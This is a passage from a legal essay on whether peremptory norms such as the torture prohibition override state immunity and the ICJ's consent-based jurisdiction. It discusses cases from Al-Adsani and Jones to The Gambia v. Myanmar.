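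The joint dissent states premise 4 clearly but offers little support for premise 3. It concludes that immunity gives way because the prohibition of torture ranks higher, without explaining what the prohibition requires that immunity forbids. Judge Pellonpää, in the majority, pointed out that if peremptory rank removes immunity from trial, it should also remove immunity from execution, which is an ordinary rule too. A court would then have to let torture victims seize embassy bank accounts and other public property if they could not collect in any other way. A supporter of the hierarchy argument can accept this consequence, but few states would.

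### *Jones* and the case for "no conflict"

In *Jones v. Saudi Arabia* (2006), Britain's House of Lords explained why the rules do not conflict, which the *Al-Adsani* majority had not done. Ronald Jones was working in Riyadh in March 2001 when a bomb injured him. He alleged that Saudi officials took him from hospital, held him for 67 days and tortured him. Three other men alleged that the Saudi authorities had tortured them after earlier bombings. Jones sued the Saudi interior ministry and an officer, and the others sued individual officials. In 2004 the Court of Appeal held that Saudi Arabia was immune but let the claims against the officials continue. The House of Lords unanimously dismissed all of the claims.

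Lord Hoffmann answered the hierarchy argument by saying that Britain does not torture anyone by granting Saudi Arabia immunity, and that Saudi Arabia does not justify torture by claiming it. Saudi Arabia objected only to an English court deciding whether torture had occurred. He and Lord Bingham relied on Hazel Fox, a leading writer on immunity. In her account, which Talmon later quoted, immunity does not contradict the prohibition but "merely diverts any breach of it to a different method of settlement".

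Lord Hoffmann thought a conflict was possible, but only if the claimants could show that the prohibition of torture had generated an additional procedural rule that entitled, or perhaps required, states to hear civil torture claims against other states. He said such a rule might be desirable and might develop, but it did not follow from the prohibition alone, and he found no evidence that states had accepted it. Lord Bingham found none either. He thought that *Ferrini* did not represent the law as states generally understood it, and that a single decision does not make a rule of international law.

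The claims against the officials failed for a related reason. A state can act only through people, so if claimants could sue its officials personally, they could get round the state's immunity.

Jones and the others then went to Strasbourg, where a chamber of seven judges held by six votes to one in *Jones and Others v. United Kingdom* (2014) that Britain had not violated their right of access to a court. On the claim against Saudi Arabia, the chamber treated the ICJ's 2012 judgment as authoritative about customary law. On the claims against the officials, it saw some emerging support for an exception in civil torture cases but thought that most of the authorities still favoured immunity, and it said that states should keep the matter under review. The vote was less close than in *Al-Adsani* partly because the ICJ had ruled in the meantime. It is weaker evidence of how the Grand Chamber would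 have voted in 2014, since only a chamber heard the case.

Talmon (2012), in *Jus Cogens after Germany v. Italy*, generalises the position by distinguishing substantive rules, which determine whether conduct is lawful, from procedural rules, which govern how substantive rules are interpreted, implemented and enforced. The two kinds of rule cannot impose incompatible duties because they concern different things. Peremptory rank forbids derogation from a prohibition, but a procedural rule that makes the prohibition harder to enforce does not derogate from it.

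Most of his article consists of examples in which nobody expects peremptory rank to remove a procedural obstacle:

- The International Criminal Court cannot try someone who committed genocide at the age of 17, because its statute excludes anyone who was under 18 at the time.
- The ICJ needs nine judges to sit, even for an urgent request to prevent genocide.
- If one country extradites a man to another for theft, the second country cannot normally try him for an earlier genocide.
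- A torture victim who misses the deadline for applying to the European Court of Human Rights cannot have it waived because of the rank of the prohibition.

These examples refute the broad claim that a peremptory norm overrides whatever hinders its enforcement, but they are less helpful on immunity. The age limit at the International Criminal Court does not prevent trial elsewhere, and a filing deadline gives the victim time to act. State immunity, by contrast, protects the wrongdoer because it is a state, and bars claims against it in the courts of every other country. Tladi made a similar point in a 2018 report to the Commission, where he linked peremptory prohibitions more closely to immunity than to the rule that international courts need a state's consent.

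Even on Talmon's account, substance and procedure are not completely separate. He accepts that a procedural rule could itself become peremptory and override ordinary procedural rules, as Lord Hoffmann had supposed. He also accepts that peremptory rank already has one procedural effect, which is to give every state the legal interest it needs to bring a claim.

Lee Caplan criticised the hierarchy argument in *State Immunity, Human Rights, and Jus Cogens* (2003) from a position less favourable to defendants. He argues that immunity is a concession by the forum state, which would otherwise have authority over disputes on its territory, rather than a right that flows from the equality of states. In his view, a peremptory prohibition does not compel the forum state to withdraw that concession, but the state has considerable freedom to do so, particularly when a foreign government has harmed the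 forum state's citizens.

### The case against the distinction

Judge Cançado Trindade's dissent in *Germany v. Italy* is the most sweeping attack on the distinction. He called it inadequate and unpersuasive and thought the majority had overlooked the values that peremptory norms protect. In his view, a breach and the duty to repair it form an indivisible whole, so a state cannot respect the prohibition while blocking reparation. He also argued that access to justice is itself peremptory and that grave international crimes are not sovereign acts.

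The claim about sovereign acts creates a problem for victims. The UN Convention against Torture covers pain that someone inflicts, instigates or tolerates in an official capacity. If a policeman's torture were not an act of the state for the purposes of immunity, the state could also deny responsibility for it. One can reply that the tests for immunity and responsibility need not match, but then the fact that the act is a crime no longer settles whether the state is immune.

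His claim about access to justice is more promising, since it supplies the procedural norm that Lord Hoffmann could not find. Antonio Cassese took the same view of access to justice as president of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon. Talmon replies that even a peremptory right of access would not automatically entitle an individual to a judicial remedy, and so would not automatically defeat immunity. That reply seems too quick, because a right of access to justice that never required a hearing would add little, and one would have to know what the right requires before deciding whether immunity is compatible with it. The greater difficulty is that a norm becomes peremptory only if states accept it as such, so the support of two eminent judges is not enough.

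Orakhelashvili, in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, objects that the distinction between substantive and procedural rules exempts immunity from a hierarchy that applies to other ordinary rules. In earlier articles that Talmon quotes, he argued that international law has no settled criteria for drawing this distinction and no body with authority to draw it. Lawyers do disagree about some rules. For example, they have classified the duty to exhaust local remedies as substantive or procedural depending on the context.

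Germany called immunity both procedural and substantive. It told the ICJ that "the entire edifice of international law" rested on a clear distinction between rules of conduct and procedures for enforcing them. But it also argued that the rules on immunity were substantive, which would have allowed it to rely on the broader immunity of 1943 to 1945. Talmon suspects that this was tactical. He answers the general objection that the distinction lacks clear criteria by saying that lawyers use many distinctions with uncertain boundaries and that a court can classify a rule when it has to. This is a fair answer, but it does not show that the classification should decide whether two rules conflict.

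Orakhelashvili wrote that the distinction must be rejected because it necessarily leads to impunity. Talmon answers that anyone who dislikes an outcome must still identify a conflict. He is right about the logic, although impunity may be a good reason for states to change the law.

The other two dissenters in 2012 relied less on hierarchy. Judge Yusuf would have denied immunity in exceptional circumstances where victims of grave crimes had no other means of redress. Judge Gaja focused on injuries suffered in the country where the court sits. He considered the law on such cases too unsettled to support a finding that all the Italian decisions were unlawful. Neither view depends on premise 3, and Gaja's would have helped only victims injured in Italy.

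### Two imaginary treaties

Suppose Countries A and B sign two treaties. In the first, each allows the other's police to torture prisoners on its territory. In the second, each promises that its courts will never hear a claim that the other has tortured someone.

The first treaty is void because it permits what a peremptory norm forbids. The second does not permit torture. Both governments remain bound by the prohibition, and an officer who tortures someone still acts unlawfully. The second treaty is procedural on Talmon's definition and seems to be valid.

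That result is easiest to accept if the treaty settles past claims. According to Talmon, states cannot waive the breach of a peremptory norm, but they can often waive its consequences. An invaded country may accept less than full compensation in a peace treaty without agreeing that the invasion was lawful. In 2004 Germany's Constitutional Court assumed for the sake of argument that the Soviet expropriations of 1945 to 1949 in eastern Germany had seriously breached peremptory norms. It still held that Germany had validly given up any claim to compensation in the 1990 treaty on reunification.

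Talmon also sets limits on such waivers. A state must know of a claim to waive it. It cannot give up the right to demand that a continuing breach stop, because this would usually amount to consent to the breach. A waiver is also invalid to the extent that it frustrates the purpose of the peremptory norm.

The imaginary treaty fits badly within those limits because it covers torture that has not yet happened. A government planning to torture dissidents abroad would value such a promise for much the same reason it would value permission. Victims could still sue in the torturing state's own courts, and other governments could still demand reparation. But if the treaty also ruled out those options and barred every prosecution, the prohibition would still exist on paper, but each government would have promised the other in advance that a breach would have no consequences. It would be very hard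 to deny that such a treaty frustrated the norm's purpose, so Talmon's own limits seem to make it invalid at least in part.

Like the second treaty, state immunity applies to future torture, but it leaves open the courts of the accused state and claims between governments. Fox's account depends on this difference, since immunity can divert a claim to another method of settlement only if another method exists. Ana, the journalist whom Country B tortured, may have no other method in practice, because Country B's judges and her own government may both be unwilling to help her. Her situation is a strong reason to doubt that immunity "diverts" claims, but it does not show that the two rules conflict in every case. A court would have to look at the alternatives open to each victim, as Yusuf proposed but the ICJ refused to do.

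The International Law Commission suggests a wider understanding of conflict than Talmon's. It does not define the word in its conclusions, but says in the commentary that two rules may be in conflict if one cannot apply both "without infringing on, or impairing, the other". A rule that keeps torture claims out of foreign courts arguably impairs the prohibition of torture. However, the Commission did not apply this understanding to immunity, and an opponent would reply that immunity impairs only one means of enforcing the prohibition. Whether there is a conflict then depends on whether the prohibition includes its enforcement.

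Haque's (2022) account of peremptory norms might favour a broader answer. He rejects the view that the ban on derogation unifies this area of law, and explains the norms and their consequences by their moral function. If he is right, immunity could conflict with a peremptory norm without derogating from it. To establish a conflict, one would still need to explain why the prohibition's moral function requires access to a foreign court rather than, say, a duty to prosecute.

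### Whether the prohibition includes a remedy

The best legal evidence for a duty to provide a remedy is Article 14 of the 1984 Convention against Torture. It requires each party to ensure in its legal system that a torture victim obtains redress and has an enforceable right to fair and adequate compensation. If this duty covers torture committed anywhere, Country A may have to let Ana bring a claim against Country B.

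Article 14 has no express territorial limit. In 1981 the group that drafted the Convention accepted a Dutch proposal to confine the article to torture committed in territory under a party's jurisdiction. The 1982 draft omitted those words, and the records do not explain why. Those who read the article as covering torture committed anywhere can argue that the drafters removed the limit. Their opponents can reply that the drafters would have discussed such a large change if they had intended it.

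The rest of the Convention supports the narrow reading. Articles 5 to 7 set out when a party must establish criminal jurisdiction over torture, including when a suspect is present on its territory and it does not extradite him. Article 14 has nothing comparable for civil claims. When the United States ratified the Convention in 1994, it recorded its understanding that Article 14 requires a party to provide a right to sue only for torture committed in territory under its jurisdiction. In *Bouzari v. Iran* (2004), brought by a man who alleged torture in Iran, the Ontario Court of Appeal held that Canada had no duty under Article 14 to provide a civil remedy for torture committed abroad.

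The Committee against Torture, which monitors compliance with the Convention, reads Article 14 more broadly. In 2005, after *Bouzari*, it criticised Canada for failing to provide civil compensation to all torture victims. Lord Bingham gave that recommendation little legal weight in *Jones*, and Lord Hoffmann stressed that the Committee cannot make law. The Committee went further in General Comment No. 3 (2012), which sets out its interpretation of the article. It said that Article 14 is not limited to victims harmed on a party's territory, and that granting immunity for torture, in violation of international law, directly conflicts with the duty to provide redress. The phrase "in violation of international law" weakens the point about immunity, because the dispute is about whether international law allows such immunity.

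The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights considered the wider question in *Naït-Liman v. Switzerland* (2018). Abdennacer Naït-Liman, a Tunisian refugee in Switzerland, wanted to sue Tunisia and a former interior minister over torture he said he had suffered in Tunis in 1992. The Swiss courts declined jurisdiction because they found that the case lacked a sufficient connection with Switzerland. The Grand Chamber upheld their decision by fifteen votes to two. It acknowledged the Committee's view but found that states had not accepted a duty to open their civil courts to torture claims from anywhere in the world.

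Even if the Committee is right about where Article 14 applies, the hierarchy argument would still be incomplete, because a treaty duty to compensate doesn't become peremptory merely because the conduct that gives rise to it violates a peremptory norm. States can make a prohibition absolute and leave the form of reparation open to negotiation, as they did in the peace treaties that the ICJ cited in 2012.

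A broad reading of Article 14 could instead help victims without relying on the higher rank of peremptory norms. Immunity is an ordinary rule, so states can agree by treaty to give it up, and the parties to the Convention would arguably have done so if Article 14 required them to hear claims against one another. But the ICJ said in *Arrest Warrant* that treaties extending criminal jurisdiction over serious crimes leave customary immunities in place. A court would probably want clearer wording than Article 14's before finding that more than 170 states had exposed themselves to civil suits in one another's courts.

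### How the International Law Commission avoided the question

In 2018 Tladi, the Commission's special rapporteur, proposed two draft conclusions that addressed part of the problem. Draft conclusion 22 would have required states to exercise criminal jurisdiction over offences prohibited by peremptory norms when committed by their nationals or on their territory. Draft conclusion 23 provided that functional immunity "shall not apply to any offence prohibited by a peremptory norm". The proposals dealt with the prosecution of officials and would not have removed a state's own immunity from a claim for damages. Tladi said that civil cases such as *Germany v. Italy* were not a guide to immunity in criminal proceedings.

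The International Law Commission was divided on both drafts, according to its record of the debate. Supporters thought that Tladi had fairly assessed the evidence and that most of it favoured removing functional immunity for these crimes. Critics replied that many states had no statute on crimes against humanity, apartheid or aggression, which was hard to reconcile with a general belief among states that they had to prosecute these crimes. Some members thought that rules about particular crimes did not belong in a text on the effects of peremptory norms in general. Others feared that the proposal would make it harder to reach agreement on two separate projects, one on crimes against humanity and the other on the immunity of officials. Orakhelashvili names Sean Murphy, Georg Nolte, Michael Wood and Evgeny Zagaynov among the opponents.

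Tladi defended his proposals but suggested a compromise. He worried that complete silence would look like evidence that functional immunity had no exceptions for these crimes. The Commission therefore replaced both drafts with a "without prejudice" clause, which drafters commonly use to state that a text does not affect an issue. The final Conclusion 22 leaves open what consequences specific peremptory norms may have under international law. Tladi explained that immunity was a question for only some of the norms, because a breach of the right of self-determination, for instance, is not a crime. The Commission adopted the commentary to the clause on 27 July 2022. The International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3600th meeting* (2022) contains no discussion of the commentary's three paragraphs.

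Orakhelashvili sees this outcome as a refusal to endorse the ICJ's approach. He notes that only a few states, such as Britain and Japan, openly opposed the primacy of peremptory norms over immunity, while Germany and the United States did not object to Conclusion 22. But Conclusion 22 left open whether the ICJ was right, so governments had no reason to object to it, and their silence does not show what they thought about immunity.

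Orakhelashvili finds more support in the first paragraph of Conclusion 14, which prevents new custom from arising if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. He argues that customary immunity therefore cannot extend to breaches of peremptory norms. The second paragraph, which covers custom older than the peremptory norm, seems to fit the history better, because courts recognised state immunity long before the prohibition of torture became peremptory. That paragraph removes the older rule only as far as it conflicts with the peremptory norm. Both paragraphs require a conflict between immunity and the peremptory norm, and whether one exists is the point in dispute.

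He also draws on the authorities in the commentary to Conclusion 14. The Commission cited *Siderman de Blake v. Argentina* (1992), in which an American appeals court said that peremptory norms prevail over all other international rules, and the joint dissent in *Al-Adsani*. As Orakhelashvili notes, the American judges thought that immunity would have to give way if international law alone governed the case, but they had to apply a US statute that contained no such exception. The Commission used both authorities to show that peremptory norms outrank custom. It also recorded, without criticism, the ICJ's finding that immunity did not conflict with peremptory norms. Conclusion 14 therefore confirms premise 4 but neither supports nor weakens premise 3.

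Victims can make a more modest argument from Conclusion 20, under which a court should, as far as possible, interpret a rule that may conflict with a peremptory norm consistently with that norm. A judge could use this to choose the narrower of two plausible readings of an immunity statute or an unsettled customary rule. But under the commentary, a judge may not go beyond the ordinary limits of interpretation, so Conclusion 20 cannot create an exception where the rule clearly grants immunity.

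### What remains of the hierarchy argument

The argument made by the judges in *Ferrini* and the *Al-Adsani* minority fails in the form they gave it, because it assumes the conflict it needs to prove. A court that dismisses a torture claim leaves the victim without a remedy, which may be a serious injustice, but it does not permit torture. The substantive-procedural distinction holds to that extent, but it does not establish that procedural rules and peremptory norms can never conflict. The imaginary treaty that closes every route to a remedy is a good reason to think they can.

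A revised argument would replace premise 3 with the claim that states have accepted a peremptory duty to give victims of torture a hearing, in a foreign court if necessary. Immunity would conflict with such a duty, so the argument would depend on whether states have accepted it. The evidence so far suggests they have not. Most governments have not opened their courts to foreign torture claims, and neither Article 14 nor the Commission's conclusions show that states believe they must.

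On Caplan's view, immunity is an ordinary rule, so states can narrow it through their practice without having to prove a conflict with a higher norm. But the first state to deny immunity may be breaking the existing rule, as the ICJ held that Italy had done.

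## Why an international court may be unable to hear the case

State immunity applies only in the national courts of other states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) faces a different obstacle, which is that it can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. Even if Ana's government had proof that Country B tortured her and was willing to sue, the Court would have to turn the case away if Country B had never accepted its jurisdiction. Several states have argued that a norm's peremptory rank should matter here too, but the Court has rejected the argument each time.

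### How a state consents

Two states can jointly send an existing dispute to the Court, as they often do over borders. A state can also consent to a case after another state has filed it. Neither is likely when a state is accused of torture or genocide, so the state bringing the case usually has to rely on consent that the accused state gave earlier, in a general declaration or a treaty.

Under Article 36 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, a state may declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over its disputes with any other state that has done the same. It may then sue those states and agrees to appear if one of them sues it, as the Court explains in *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022). Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction, although no state has to make a declaration. Iceland made one in February 2026, bringing the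 number of states with declarations to 75, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief*. The UN has 193 members. Of the five permanent members of its Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force. France ended its declaration in 1974, and the United States ended its own in 1986.

States that accept the Court's jurisdiction can also exclude certain disputes from it. In 1994 Canada excluded disputes about its measures against fishing boats in part of the north-west Atlantic. The following year its officers boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas there, and in 1998 the Court held by twelve votes to five that it could not hear Spain's complaint. A Canadian declaration reproduced in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, allows Canada to change its reservations at any time with immediate effect. In 2023 Canada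 added a requirement that other states give six months' written notice before suing it. A government with both provisions can wait for notice of a case and then exclude the dispute before the other state can sue. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the combined result an effective withdrawal.

Many treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice. Article IX of the 1948 Genocide Convention covers disputes about its "interpretation, application or fulfilment", including a state's responsibility for genocide. Article 30 of the Convention against Torture is similar, but the claimant state must first try negotiation and then propose arbitration. Such conditions are part of a state's consent to the Court's jurisdiction, so the Court cannot hear a case if the claimant has skipped one, as it held in *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2006).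 A state can often join the treaty but reject the clause by entering a reservation. China, India and the United States, for example, have entered reservations to Article IX. They are still bound not to commit genocide, but another state cannot take them to the Court under the Convention without their agreement.

### The absent state

Even when both parties have consented, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to judge a third state that has not consented. This rule comes from *Monetary Gold* (1954). In 1943 German forces took more than two tonnes of gold from Rome, and an arbitrator later found that it had belonged to Albania. Britain wanted the gold because Albania had not paid the damages that the ICJ had awarded for mine explosions that killed British sailors. Italy wanted it because Albania had seized a bank in which Italy held most of the shares. Italy brought the case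 against Britain, France and the United States, which controlled the gold, and all three accepted the Court's jurisdiction. But the Court could not give Italy the gold without first deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. The Court declined to decide the claim because Albania's legal interests would have been "the very subject-matter of the decision".

The Court applied the rule to a peremptory norm in *East Timor* (1995). Indonesia had invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975. In 1989 Australia signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil under the sea between Australia and East Timor. Portugal sued Australia for violating the East Timorese people's right of self-determination. Portugal and Australia had made declarations under Article 36, but Indonesia had not.

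Portugal argued that it was complaining only about Australia's conduct. It also argued that the right of self-determination creates obligations *erga omnes*, which Australia owed to every state whatever Indonesia had done. The Court called this description of the right "irreproachable" but added, in paragraph 29, that the *erga omnes* character of a rule and the rule of consent to jurisdiction are "two different things". The Court could not decide whether Australia could lawfully make the treaty with Indonesia without also deciding whether Indonesia was lawfully in East Timor, so it refused, by fourteen votes to two, to rule.

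Judge Weeramantry, one of the two dissenters, thought Australia's own duty to respect the right of self-determination could be judged separately. His view has some merit. To show that a state broke its duty not to recognise or help maintain the result of a serious breach, a claimant nearly always has to show that another state committed the breach. If that other state has not consented to the court's jurisdiction, the *Monetary Gold* rule can protect the state that helped it.

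The *Monetary Gold* rule has limits. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia over damage from phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had administered the island jointly with Australia. A ruling against Australia might have had implications for the other two, but the Court did not have to decide on their responsibility first. When Nicaragua sued Germany over its support for Israel, Germany relied on *Monetary Gold* because Israel was not a party. In April 2024 the Court refused Nicaragua's request for interim measures by fifteen votes to one, without settling Germany's objection.

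### Rwanda's reservation

In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over massacres and other abuses during the war in eastern Congo. Rwanda had made no declaration under Article 36, so Congo put forward eleven other grounds for jurisdiction. *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2006), the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, examines each one.

Some of Congo's grounds for jurisdiction failed quickly. Rwanda was not a party to the Convention against Torture. The convention on discrimination against women required Congo to propose arbitration, and Congo could not show that it had. Congo replied that negotiations with Rwanda had been impossible, but the Court would not presume that a proposal to arbitrate would have failed. Congo also argued that Rwanda had accepted jurisdiction by taking part in the proceedings. The Court rejected this argument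 because Rwanda had appeared only to contest jurisdiction.

The Genocide Convention was a more promising basis for jurisdiction, since both states were parties. Rwanda had joined in 1975 with a reservation to Article IX. In 1995, the year after the genocide of the Tutsi, a presidential decree withdrew all of Rwanda's treaty reservations, and the country's official journal published it. But Rwanda never notified the other parties or the UN Secretary-General, and the Court held that a withdrawal takes effect internationally only on notification. In March 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told a UN human rights meeting that the remaining reservations would "shortly be withdrawn". The Court found this too vague to bind Rwanda.

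Congo then argued that the reservation was invalid because the prohibition of genocide is peremptory. In paragraph 64 the Court agreed that the prohibition is "assuredly" peremptory, but held that this cannot by itself give the Court jurisdiction over a dispute. The reservation excluded one method of settling disputes and left Rwanda bound not to commit genocide. The Court repeated in paragraph 125 that neither the *erga omnes* character nor the peremptory rank of a norm creates an exception to the rule that states must consent to its jurisdiction. By fifteen votes to two it found that it had no jurisdiction. It added that states remain responsible for unlawful acts whether or not they have accepted its jurisdiction.

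Judge Koroma dissented. He accepted that states may usually enter reservations to clauses on settling disputes, but not where the clause is the reason the treaty exists. Article IX is the only article of the Genocide Convention that expressly mentions a state's responsibility for genocide, and he thought a state that rejects it defeats much of the Convention's purpose. Five judges who had voted with the majority wrote that the Court should reconsider whether such reservations are valid.

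Koroma's argument is stronger than Congo's argument from rank, because it depends on the purpose of this particular treaty. If he is right, a state that joins the Convention must accept Article IX. But it is unclear what a court should do about an invalid reservation. It could ignore the reservation, which would bind the state to a clause it had expressly refused, or it could treat the state as never having validly joined the Convention, which would leave the Court without jurisdiction under Article IX anyway. Congo had also weakened its position by not objecting when Rwanda made the reservation.

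The Court's answer to the argument from rank seems right, and it is easier to defend than the 2012 ruling on immunity. An Italian court already has authority over claims for injuries in Italy, and immunity removes some of that authority. The ICJ has no authority over a state until that state consents. A peremptory norm would therefore have to create jurisdiction, not just remove an obstacle to it, and states have never accepted that it does.

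Congo also sued Uganda over the same war. Uganda had made a declaration under Article 36, so the Court could examine the evidence. In December 2005 it held by sixteen votes to one that Uganda had violated the prohibition on the use of force, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. The Court never ruled on Congo's allegations against Rwanda, which were at least as grave.

### What a treaty clause lets the Court judge

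A state that relies on a treaty clause for jurisdiction can complain only about breaches of that treaty. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued what was then Yugoslavia in 1993, and by the time of the judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the only basis for jurisdiction was Article IX of the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice upheld its jurisdiction by ten votes to five, but it could rule only on genocide and related acts such as complicity. It said it had no power to rule on other violations of human rights or the laws of war, even if the rules breached were peremptory.

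This mattered because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The Court found overwhelming evidence of mass killings across Bosnia, but held that Bosnia had not proved this intent outside Srebrenica. The Court said the killings elsewhere might be war crimes or crimes against humanity, but it had no jurisdiction to decide whether they were.

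The Court did find that the Bosnian Serb army committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's analysis that also covers the earlier cases, explains that the judges could not attribute the killings to Serbia. They held by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, by twelve to three that it had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, and by fourteen to one that it had failed to cooperate with the UN tribunal prosecuting those responsible. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), also brought under Article IX, the Court found serious crimes by both sides but no intent to destroy a group. It rejected Croatia's claim by fifteen votes to two and Serbia's counter-claim unanimously.

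Because Article IX covers only disputes about genocide, states have an incentive to describe atrocities as genocide, which is among the hardest crimes to prove. If they fail to prove it, the accused government can present the result as an acquittal, even though the Court may have had no power to consider other crimes. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect people in war, have no comparable clause. There is no general treaty on crimes against humanity yet, but the UN has scheduled a conference to negotiate one in 2028 and 2029.

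Ukraine tried a more inventive use of Article IX. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it claimed to be stopping a genocide by Ukraine in the Donbas region. Neither state had made a declaration under Article 36, and no treaty clause gave the Court jurisdiction over the invasion itself. Ukraine therefore argued that Russia had abused the Genocide Convention by making a false accusation of genocide and using it to justify force. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations while the case continued, but Russia did not comply.

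In February 2024 the Court held, by twelve votes to four, that it could not hear the parts of this claim about the invasion and Russia's recognition of two breakaway regions. It reasoned that even if Russia had accused Ukraine in bad faith and invaded on that pretext, this would not in itself have violated the Genocide Convention. Russia might have violated other rules, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but Article IX did not cover them. By thirteen votes to three, the Court kept Ukraine's request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, so the remaining claim concerned Ukraine's conduct rather than Russia's.

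In March 2025 Sudan brought a case against the United Arab Emirates at the International Court of Justice. It accused the Emirates of complicity in genocide against the Masalit, a people of western Darfur, by arming and financing the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. The Emirates denied it. They had joined the Genocide Convention in 2005 with a reservation to Article IX, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes under the Convention. Because of that reservation, on 5 May 2025 the Court refused interim measures by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven.

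The second vote was close because the judges disagreed about removing the case so early. In 2002 the Court had also refused interim measures against Rwanda, but it kept Congo's case on its list and heard full argument on Rwanda's reservation before dismissing the case in 2006. Seven judges would have kept Sudan's case too. A full hearing would have let the Court reconsider whether such reservations are valid, as five of its judges had urged in 2006. Removing the case saved both states the cost of arguing a point the Court had already decided, but made that reconsideration less likely.

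### Two cases that a clause opened

In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the same kind of clause, Article 30 of the Convention against Torture, gave the court jurisdiction. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whose government had tortured and killed opponents, had lived in Senegal since 1990. The Convention required Senegal to investigate him and then either extradite him or submit his case to its prosecutors. Belgium, where some of his alleged victims had filed complaints, asked for his extradition and later sued Senegal. Unlike Congo, Belgium had proposed arbitration, in June 2006, and had waited more than the required six months without agreement.

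The Court unanimously found that it had jurisdiction over these duties. It also held that Belgium did not need to show special injury, because the duties are obligations *erga omnes partes*, which each party to the treaty owes to all the others, so any party may demand compliance. The Court found, by fourteen votes to two, that Senegal had failed to investigate in time and to submit the case for prosecution. It unanimously ordered Senegal to submit the case without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. But the ICJ held, by fourteen to two, that it had no jurisdiction over Belgium's claims under customary law, because the parties had no dispute about those duties when Belgium filed its case.

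Article 30 of the Convention against Torture could help Ana in the same way. If Countries A and B are both parties to the convention and neither has opted out of this clause, Country A could sue Country B over her torture. Any other party that has accepted the clause could also sue Country B.

The Gambia went further than Belgium by suing over victims with whom it had no connection. In 2017 Myanmar's security forces carried out what the government called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under Article IX of the Genocide Convention, with the support of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, no uninjured state had previously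 brought a case under the Convention.

Myanmar objected that the Organisation, not The Gambia, was the real applicant, and only states can sue. It also relied on its reservation to Article VIII of the Convention, under which states can ask UN bodies to act, and argued that only an injured state could complain. Bangladesh was the state most affected, but it had a reservation to Article IX. In July 2022 the International Court of Justice, in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2022), rejected every objection and voted fifteen to one to hear the case. It held that Article VIII concerns political action and does not govern access to the Court. It also held that all parties to the Convention have a common interest in preventing genocide, so the nationality of the victims doesn't matter and Bangladesh's position did not affect The Gambia's rights.

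The Court had jurisdiction under Article IX, to which neither party had made a reservation. Because the obligation was *erga omnes*, the common interest in compliance also gave The Gambia standing, the right to bring the claim. The Gambia needed the obligation's *erga omnes* character only to answer the objection that it was the wrong claimant, whereas Portugal and Congo had tried to use it to make up for missing consent.

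In its judgment on the merits of 19 November 2026, the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide through killings, serious bodily or mental harm and measures to prevent births. The Court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. The majority included Dire Tladi, the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on peremptory norms, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026).

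The judges disagreed mainly about intent. The majority kept the test from earlier judgments, which required that an intent to destroy the group be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. It added that a government may have a military aim and a genocidal intent at the same time. It inferred the intent from a wide range of facts taken together, including hate speech, attacks on children, displacement and the resettlement of Rohingya land. Akin reports that the six dissenters thought the majority had not excluded other reasonable explanations and had weakened the standard of proof. The Convention does not list displacement as an act of genocide, so the Court could treat it only as evidence of intent and, as in the Bosnian case, could not rule on it as a separate crime.

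The Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent and punish genocide and had broken a January 2020 interim order to preserve evidence. It rejected a claim about incitement. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that The Gambia may claim reparation on behalf of the Rohingya victims. Myanmar must let refugees return safely and compensate for harm it cannot undo.

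As of December 2026, the Court's finding that Myanmar broke the law is final, but the case continues on reparation. Myanmar has two years to report on the steps it has taken and to propose compensation, and the Court will settle the amount and form in a later phase, according to the IIMM's *ICJ*, the case page of the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar. CNA's *What's next after the UN court's historic Rohingya genocide ruling?* (2026) notes that the deadline is for the report, not for payment. Seven years after The Gambia filed its case, Myanmar has paid the Rohingya no compensation.

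### Treaties that violate peremptory norms

One clause, Article 66(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, does give the ICJ jurisdiction specifically because a peremptory norm is at issue. It covers disputes about Articles 53 and 64, the provisions on treaties that conflict with peremptory norms. Some governments feared in 1969 that others would use these vague provisions to escape inconvenient treaties, and Article 66(a) was part of the response. If states cannot settle such a dispute within twelve months of an objection, any of them may take it to the ICJ, unless they all agree on arbitration. France was still dissatisfied and cast the only vote against the Convention.

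The Court does not appear to have decided any case under Article 66(a). Congo tried to use the article against Rwanda in 2002, arguing that Rwanda's reservation was part of the Genocide Convention and was void because it prevented the enforcement of a peremptory norm. The Court replied that the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties concluded after it entered into force between the states concerned. It entered into force between Congo and Rwanda in 1980, but the Genocide Convention dates from 1948 and both states had joined it by 1975. The Court also held that Article 66 is not customary law, so it binds only states that have accepted it by treaty.

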